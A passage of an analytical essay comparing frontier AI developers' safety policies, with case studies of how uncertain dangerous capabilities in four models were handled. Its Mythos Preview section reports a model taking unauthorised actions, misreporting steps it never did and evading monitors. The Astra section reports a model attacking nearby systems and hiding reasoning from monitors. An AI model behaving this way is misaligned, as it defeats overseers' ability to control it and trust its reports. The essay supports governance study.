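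Google ties its requirements to release much more firmly. If a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk with deployment safeguards before releasing it externally, but the framework explicitly exempts internal use and further development. Google's reasoning seems to be that outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it. This is mostly right, but it means other controls must address malicious employees. For models that could automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development.

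Securing the weights is a separate requirement, which Google can satisfy in several ways. It can meet its own recommended security level, judge existing measures adequate (for instance, because they match what others apply to similar models), or decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The last option is surprising in a rule about preventing theft, because it lets the company give away the weights it would otherwise have to protect.

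Meta restricts development as well as release at the Critical risk level. Development may continue only if Meta has completed its risk assessments, put safeguards in place, and shown that the safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta says this may be difficult because the access controls needed to keep such a model's weights safe could be incompatible with active development, in which a larger team has to work with the model. These conditions could therefore force Meta to stop development.

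Oddly, Meta's security rules make a weaker promise for more dangerous models. At the Critical level, Meta promises to prevent tampering and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The High level, which covers less dangerous models, has no such qualification. Perhaps Meta thinks complete protection is less realistic at Critical, where the most capable attackers would be interested.

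Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also recommends to the industry that developers with models able to automate research restrict even their most privileged employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic sets out many of its detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not hard commitments.

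Anthropic has firmer deadlines for disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model can be in use during those 30 days, so the requirement does more to inform outsiders than to contain the model.

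OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's and the EU's rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework's processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### Who makes the decision

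All four companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives those who disagree something specific to challenge. OpenAI may limit access to highly sensitive information.

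At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. This extra approval is sensible because any company could make that argument whenever it wanted to release a model.

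Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level together. According to one passage, either of them can then approve deployment, but according to another, the Chief AI Officer must approve it. Meta presumably intended the second, since the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer. At Google, an unspecified "appropriate governance function" can waive the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

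### When a competitor is less careful

A company that applies expensive safeguards may lose customers to one that does not, and the safeguards may do little for the public if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Three of the four policies explicitly account for this.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements without saying so, but safeguards could still weaken gradually across companies. If a third company dropped its safeguards, and two others each kept theirs slightly more protective than the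 other's last position, both could still end up with much weaker safeguards than they began with.

The Safety Advisory Group can also take competitors into account without invoking this clause. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

Google considers competitors' models as part of its ordinary test of acceptable risk. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other publicly available models are just as capable and have few safeguards. Google does not apply OpenAI's conditions to this judgement, so outsiders may find it harder to tell when a competitor's weak safeguards have influenced a decision.

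Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Critics have disputed how the new policy affects the company's earlier commitment to pause.

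Meta's risk thresholds make no allowance for other companies' dangerous models. Meta counts an outcome as a new risk if people could not bring it about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Similarly, OpenAI measures a model's help in biology against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures a model's help with novel weapons against the AI models of 2023. Competitors' newer models therefore don't affect whether OpenAI and Anthropic find a capability dangerous, but they can affect how the companies respond.

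### Whether a warning counts as a safeguard

None of the four policies treats a warning as a sufficient response to a dangerous capability. OpenAI lists three ways to argue that a model is safe from malicious users. The company can show that they cannot get harmful help because the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. Asking users to behave well does not by itself support any of these arguments. The third needs some evidence about who the users are, so a disclaimer is not enough.

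OpenAI calls its examples of safeguards illustrative, so the framework does not formally rule out warnings. But the company must specify how it will measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective the safeguard must be. A warning in the terms of service would be unlikely to pass a test against a determined attacker.

Anthropic says a usage policy can be part of an adequate safeguard if the developer detects violations quickly, acts on them, and makes a strong case that attackers cannot easily get around these measures. Enforcement is what counts, and the policy mainly tells the enforcers what to look for. Google's examples of deployment safeguards are safety training and "monitoring and response". Meta requires a developer's safeguards to be validated, and a warning against weapons work would almost certainly fail that requirement.

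Usage policies matter more for risks that a company leaves out of its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the ability to change people's political beliefs, from the capabilities it tracks. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response.

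Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond but found the argument for dropping the persuasion category "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI's first framework had set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. A usage restriction seems unlikely to contain a model with that ability. Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation.

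### How the policies have changed

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its first framework on 18 December 2023. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, it required tests at least every time "effective training compute" doubled. The company therefore had to do some testing during a large training run, even if it wasn't planning a release.

Version 2, in April 2025, moved the emphasis to deployment. OpenAI now tests models before it deploys them, and also tests a version during development if its forecasts suggest that a severe risk could arise before deployment. OpenAI said that it could increasingly improve models without major new training runs, so it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. A schedule based on training compute might have missed some of those improvements. But early testing now depends on a forecast,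 so a risk that OpenAI doesn't foresee may go untested until shortly before deployment.

The same revision removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work, and added the clause about competitors.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework and connected safeguards across training and deployment. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, and the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September, still under the Preparedness Framework, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

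OpenAI had expected to make the update before its first Critical model, but did not do so in time. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A version 3 of the Preparedness Framework does not seem to have followed, so anyone who reads only version 2 will miss much of what the company now requires during development.

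Anthropic has revised its policy far more often, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The board must approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes what changed. Frequent revision keeps a policy close to what the company does, but it also makes any single promise less dependable, since the company can rewrite a rule before it has a model that would trigger the rule.

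Meta had published the first version of its Frontier AI Framework by April 2025, when OpenAI credited it with influencing the *Preparedness Framework*. That version required Meta to stop development at the Critical level. Version 2 instead requires it to "develop with mitigations". The two versions require almost the same evidence, but Version 2 describes the default outcome as continuing development rather than stopping it.

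### Vague or flexible?

The most detailed comparison is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, responds to them, and governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The team also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice already present in any of the twelve policies. No company scored above 35%, so the median company was at least 17 percentage points below what it could have achieved by copying others. Closing the remaining gap from 52% to 100% would have required practices that no company had fully adopted.

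A defined capability threshold for pausing development was one of the elements most often missing from company safety policies. METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements that safety policies have in common. Both findings can be true because a company can write that it would stop if it lacked adequate safeguards without defining the capability level at which it would stop or what "adequate" means.

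These scores measure only what the policies say. A company may act carefully despite a vague policy, as OpenAI did when it tightened controls on Astra before confirming anything, or it may ignore an excellent one. Anthropic and Google have also published new versions of their policies since the study by Stelling and colleagues, while OpenAI's framework is the same one the study assessed.

The companies have a reasonable case for not fixing every detail. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed. Meta also has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to what a model can do. A policy written in 2023 around the hardest tests of the time would now give the same result for every frontier model. If a policy prescribed one type of filter, the developer might have to keep it after attackers had learned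 to defeat it, and spend money on compliance when that money would do more good elsewhere.

But the flexibility goes well beyond tests and filters. Google asks whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and OpenAI whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. Each company's staff decide what these words mean. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

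Much of the vagueness is unnecessary, even if the science is unsettled. A developer may not know which hacking test will be informative in two years, but it can decide now which safeguards will start immediately if a test is inconclusive, how long they will last, and who must approve removing them. OpenAI's August rules on monitoring, for example, specify which models they cover and set a deadline for clearing an alarm or pausing the work. Anthropic's earlier rule left the choice of tests open but specified what would happen if the company could not rule out a capability.

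## How developers decided in four uncertain cases

Anthropic had to apply that earlier rule in May 2025, when its tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4. Over the next sixteen months, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide what to do with a model whose dangers were still uncertain. Most of what outsiders know about these four decisions comes from the companies' own reports.

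### Claude Opus 4: a result just inside the limit

Anthropic began preparing stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had any results for Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons not to need them, but it had improved on some of the related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then decided to give its next top model these protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted them ready in time and expected the first version to need debugging.

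The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. To test this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group and 63% to the group with Opus 4.

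Anthropic calculated an "uplift" of 2.53 for Opus 4, meaning that people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. In its analysis, Anthropic had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and treated an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. The result was below the limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out.

This caution makes sense given how little the trial could measure. Each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. Moving the two scores to opposite ends of their margins gives an uplift from 1.3 to 6.3, a crude range that extends past both of Anthropic's limits. The trial also could not have reached the upper limit, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. It could therefore have cleared the model or left it in doubt, but could not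 have confirmed the danger by that measure.

The other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Level set in advance | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% counts against the capability; above 80% counts as a sign of it | 83% |
| Second long virology task | As for the first task | 72% |
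| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. However, Anthropic thought the human grading made these scores unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical mistakes.

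Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and, at the same time, released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4's figure may be a little low because the participants used an earlier, probably less capable version.

ASL-3 combined the weight security described earlier with barriers at release. Classifiers monitored requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because, like OpenAI, it expected a weapon-maker to need help repeatedly over a long period. It offered rewards to outsiders who found such jailbreaks, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some filters.

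Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". The policy then in force, as Anthropic summarised it in its announcement, left the company less choice than this suggests, because once the tests had failed to clear Opus 4, releasing it without ASL-3 would have broken the policy. Anthropic did freely choose to build the protections before it had a result. Without that head start, it would presumably have had to delay the release.

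Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The following month, Ho and Berg questioned whether tests like these measure the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found that using leading models from that summer did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the work, so better plans on paper may not lead to more success in the laboratory.

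### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an early warning

Google faced a similar doubt that August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model for difficult reasoning problems. The model was different enough from its predecessors to prompt a full safety review, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google thought Deep Think might have reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The alert was for "Uplift Level 1", the level at which a model could significantly help attackers with few resources.

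The Decoder also says this crossed a critical threshold, which overstates the finding. It was unclear whether Deep Think had reached even the alert threshold. Because Google deliberately sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels, it was also unclear how far a model at that threshold would be from the dangerous capability.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, as under the current version, an alert led to an investigation, with outside experts if necessary, but not to any particular restriction. Google released the model to the public, and its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. Google gave a slower, stronger version, which could spend hours on a mathematical problem, only to selected mathematicians and researchers. That limit did not apply to the public version.

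The alert led to more investigation, but the broader question stayed open. According to Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company was still looking for other ways its models could plausibly give meaningful help to someone causing harm.

Anthropic and Google had similar doubts about similar threats within about three months of each other. Anthropic's policy specified a package of protections for a model it could not clear, whereas Google's policy left more to the company's judgement after the alert. The companies had promised different things, but this does not show that Deep Think had weaker safeguards than Opus 4.

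### Claude Mythos Preview: one day of review, then a few partners

Concerns about Mythos Preview began during training, when early signs suggested the model was unusually capable. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems if staff used it widely. Previously, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

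Specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They put the model through simulated situations, including some in which they suppressed its awareness of being tested, and looked for deliberate underperformance. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see what the model would do. Security experts tried to get it to steal its own weights, and it refused.

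The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals, but it found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing. The model also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out. Research leaders accepted the recommendation to go ahead, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The review missed the worst problems. During later testing and internal use, early versions of the model took actions Anthropic had not authorised, some of them outside their test environments. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It acknowledges that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

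The most worrying behaviour was difficult to catch partly because it was rare and appeared in long tasks, which Anthropic's automated tests struggle to imitate. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, testers would need to examine about 30,000 independent outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and those outputs would have to come from the kind of task in which the behaviour appears. Keeping the group of testers small limited both the danger and the variety of work they gave the model. The one-day deadline encouraged them to look for obvious failures.

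Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests in the tools staff actually use. A day of review could catch a model that readily tried to steal its own weights, but it was a poor test of what would happen over weeks of office work. In this case, monitoring during internal use was more informative.

#### Should the February risk report have covered it?

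Anthropic also published version 3 of its safety policy and its first Risk Report on 24 February. The most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6. Under the policy, a Risk Report must cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Mythos Preview arguably belongs here because Anthropic was already worried enough to create a new review for it. The company later concluded that the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released. Anthropic also considered it the company's best-aligned model, but more capable models can do more damage when they go wrong, and people tend to give them harder tasks and more freedom.

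The argument against including the model in the report is that the rule depends on what Anthropic determines, and the one-day review had found no reason to keep the model from staff. Internal use also began only on the day the report came out, possibly after its release. Anthropic could have avoided the question more easily by waiting one more day to give staff access, which suggests the shared date was not an attempt to keep the model out of the report.

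On a literal reading, the omission was probably allowed, but it left readers with an assessment of Anthropic's risks that excluded the model its staff were about to use widely. A rule that applies only after a company determines that a model poses significant extra risk works least well for new models, which the company has had little time to assess. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

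#### Why Anthropic did not release it generally

By April there was little doubt that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws, because it had done so in major operating systems and web browsers. It also solved all 35 challenges in one set of hacking tests in each of ten attempts. Outside testers found that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

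Its performance against strong defences was less certain. The model failed in a simulation of industrial systems and found no new flaws in a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The networks it defeated had no active defences and little security monitoring. The testers cautioned that a larger computing budget would probably have improved its results.

Anthropic gave access only to a limited number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its most restrictive release decision therefore came from a judgement outside the policy,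 which is to the company's credit, but someone reading the policy could not have predicted the decision.

Anthropic relied mainly on limiting access to its partners. It monitored their use for signs of cyber misuse but did not block requests automatically, because filters could have stopped legitimate defensive work. Its terms restricted partners to cybersecurity, and it warned them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. The partners had good reason to heed that warning because their own systems were at risk. A partner's employee who wanted to misuse the model would have faced monitoring and possible loss of access, but no automatic cyber filter.

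Restricting Mythos to partners gave Anthropic about two months to prepare stronger protections for a wider group of users. In June, the company released a safer version. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described that release as "deliberately more conservative".

### Astra: from suspicion to release in 27 days

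OpenAI had slowed its research before it suspected that Astra might be at the Critical level. During a test that summer, other OpenAI models had intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

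Tests over a few days in early August showed significant advances in Astra's coding and cybersecurity capabilities. Based on these results and the opinions of experts, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. An official told Axios that OpenAI also voluntarily informed the White House that it planned to delay the release.

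#### Two reasons for slowing down

OpenAI introduced two sets of restrictions within a few weeks, so it is easy to overestimate how many of them resulted from the suspicion. The table separates the two sets, based mainly on the company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
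| A two-week pause in some frontier reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary staff use | The suspicion about Astra |
| Stricter isolation and encryption for Astra, and a pause in Astra work that did not meet the new standard | The suspicion about Astra |
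| More testing of Astra's release safeguards, and a delay to its release | The suspicion about Astra |
| Holding back the largest planned training run | Both, as far as OpenAI's explanation shows |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI mentioned both the incident and Astra's possible Critical capability before describing the pause. On 1 September, it said more specifically that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure.

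OpenAI therefore restricted Astra on suspicion alone, while the broader halt across its research followed an actual security failure. Without that failure, the company might still have tightened its controls on Astra, but it is much less clear that it would have interrupted work on other models.

Because of the suspicion, OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then gave it to a restricted group before making it more widely available as a coding agent. This resembles Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's restrictions lasted longer than a day. OpenAI continued to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, and people could stop that work if they received an alert.

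#### Restarting the largest run

The large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra. The company restarted it on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

OpenAI did not announce that Astra had reached the Critical level until four days later. It had made the restart depend on the security of the training environment rather than on a final decision about whether Astra was Critical. This gave the pause a definite end point, and the remaining doubt about Astra mattered less if the environment was secure enough for a Critical model.

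This approach fails if the environment is not secure enough. The run was meant to produce successors to a model that OpenAI already suspected of Critical capability. The breach of 20 September, which led to another pause, showed that the August requirements had left at least one gap.

#### The evidence that confirmed the suspicion

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. This score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the flaws were already public and the model may have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

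The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less output. During the test, it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized in training.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra widely used, hardened software and a goal. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

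Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 (38%) of Irregular's 226 tasks on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular never saw Astra defeat a target with all its defences in place, and both models failed all seven of the hardest tasks.

One of the two ways to reach Critical requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had strong examples from a browser and an operating system, but Irregular's tests suggested that Astra's success did not extend to every strong defence. Whether the evidence covered "many" systems was partly a matter of judgement. The case for Critical was much stronger than it had been on 7 August, but some doubt remained after confirmation.

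#### Making the model harder to misuse

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and harmful actions Astra might take on its own. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, then tested it with prompts attacking models had designed to defeat earlier versions. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so practice against a familiar attacker does not fully explain the improvement.

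Because of the other 8.5%, OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It added classifiers that checked the model's internal activity and its messages, and it applied stricter rules to accounts it considered high-risk. OpenAI's automated searches still found new ways to get help with attacks, and the company then tried to block those methods. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

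OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs when it lacked its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the test covers a known failure and does not rule out different ones.

Astra's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as not to mention the question. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model with this much control could more easily hide something from a monitor that reads its reasoning, though OpenAI had seen this mainly when it told the model to do so.

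OpenAI also monitored Astra's actions after release. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a task, but a harmful action may happen first. It also cannot automatically pause some tasks that customers run through the API. Because of these limits, Astra's own behaviour was an important part of the safety argument.

#### General release, with different levels of access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September. This version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked advanced work such as creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

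Defenders sometimes need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations under standard access and 92% under the Daybreak Blue programme. For authorised simulated attacks, it completed 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that the programme does not allow.

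The same model could therefore be very useful for an attack from one account but of little use from another. This let OpenAI release Astra without giving everyone its strongest cyber skills, but it also made verified defenders' accounts valuable targets. Individual users had to turn on stronger account security before they could use Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some useful defensive work. These notices explained the barriers to honest customers but did not prevent anyone from using Astra for an attack.

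### What changed before confirmation, and what came after

| Model | Measures taken while the danger was uncertain | Measures taken after stronger evidence | Role of warnings and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological filters and stronger weight security | None, since Anthropic never announced a confirmation | A record of following the usage policy helped organisations qualify for exemptions |
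| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Closer assessment of the risk | None that followed from a confirmed critical level | Google disclosed the alert |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A one-day review before internal use, and filters for biological risk | Release only to partners, once the hacking ability was clear | Terms limited the purpose, and warnings addressed reckless actions |
| Astra | Stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and a delay to release | The Critical designation and the announcement of limited cyber access | Notices explained interruptions, and OpenAI could enforce its usage policy with bans |

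A company that adds safeguards only after confirming a dangerous capability might wait only weeks in cybersecurity, but in biology it might never add them. OpenAI could test Astra directly by asking it to attack real software in a laboratory, and it reached a conclusion in less than four weeks. Anthropic could not ask anyone to build a biological weapon, and almost a year after the Opus 4 decision it still could not say with confidence whether a much stronger model had crossed a similar threshold.

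Even for Astra, OpenAI changed more when it suspected the model was Critical than when it confirmed this. By 1 September, it had isolated the model, encrypted its weights and extended its monitoring. If it had waited for the formal finding, staff would have continued some work on a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 more days. Because OpenAI started early, the release safeguards were also nearly ready when the finding came.

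Anthropic's early response to Mythos Preview was much lighter than OpenAI's to Astra, and Anthropic imposed its strongest restriction only after the model's hacking ability was clear. The one-day delay allowed a quick check but was too short to show how the model would behave in long tasks. OpenAI kept its early restrictions on Astra in place while testing continued. That is the better approach when a danger may take weeks to appear, although a recent security failure had convinced OpenAI that the inconvenience was worthwhile.

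None of the developers relied on a disclaimer to stop an attacker in these four cases. Warnings and terms mattered most for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic had chosen the users and deliberately did not apply automatic cyber filters to them. Anthropic could reasonably ask a software maintainer to avoid reckless uses of the model, because the maintainer wanted to avoid the same harm. For Astra, which anyone could use, OpenAI restricted access to the capability and used its notices to tell honest customers why their work might be stopped.

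## What caution costs and how competition affects it

When Astra interrupts an honest customer's work, that customer bears part of the burden of OpenAI's caution. Who bears the burden depends on the measure. Restrictions during development mostly take up the developer's time and computing power, barriers at release also hinder legitimate users, and disclaimers require almost nothing from the developer.

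### What the 20% measures

The best-known figure for the overhead of development restrictions comes from OpenAI, which said on 18 August 2026 that its new monitoring used "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights, so the figure covers only the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI added that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

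eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) made the overhead sound larger than it is by comparing it to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power, 40 of them to run models it has to monitor. The monitoring would take 8 more units, or 20% of those 40. Even if all 100 units went to monitored work, the monitoring would take 20 units out of a total of 120, which is a sixth.

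According to eWeek, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. But the way a lab divides its computing power can still affect them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes extra computing power for safety from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes it from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models.

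In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. The results suggest that a lab could reduce risk substantially without slowing its capability research, if its customers accepted less service.

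Security probably costs more than monitoring. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Security work also takes up skilled people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, worries that the company's focus on preventing the theft of model weights may have led it to neglect more ordinary security.

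### What filters cost honest users

About a third of what ChatGPT agent's biology monitor flagged in one test was harmless, but OpenAI had deliberately filled that test with hard cases. Ordinary traffic contains far more harmless requests, so even a filter that rarely blocks them can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service receives a million harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones a day, and its filter blocks 0.5% of the harmless questions and 95% of the dangerous ones. It would block 5,000 harmless questions and 95 dangerous ones, so about 98% of the blocked questions would be harmless.

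A filter that errs on only one harmless question in 200 works very well for most users, but it seriously hinders the few whose ordinary work looks dangerous. For example, an honest security researcher who has not yet passed OpenAI's checks loses nearly all of Astra's help with showing that a software flaw is serious.

A company can write a disclaimer in an afternoon, and it doesn't block any users. Users who follow it do the extra work, and if they ignore it, the harm may fall on someone who never saw it. Companies therefore have an incentive to use warnings even where restrictions are needed. In the worked example of expected losses, a developer that counted only its own spending would choose the warning, which costs 0.5, over the full set of restrictions, which costs 35, however likely the danger was.

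### The defender's objection

Restricting a model that is good at finding software flaws also withholds it from the people who repair them. When OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra, it noted that such models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. If a developer doesn't release its best model for finding flaws, software owners can't use it, and criminals may still find the flaws by other means.

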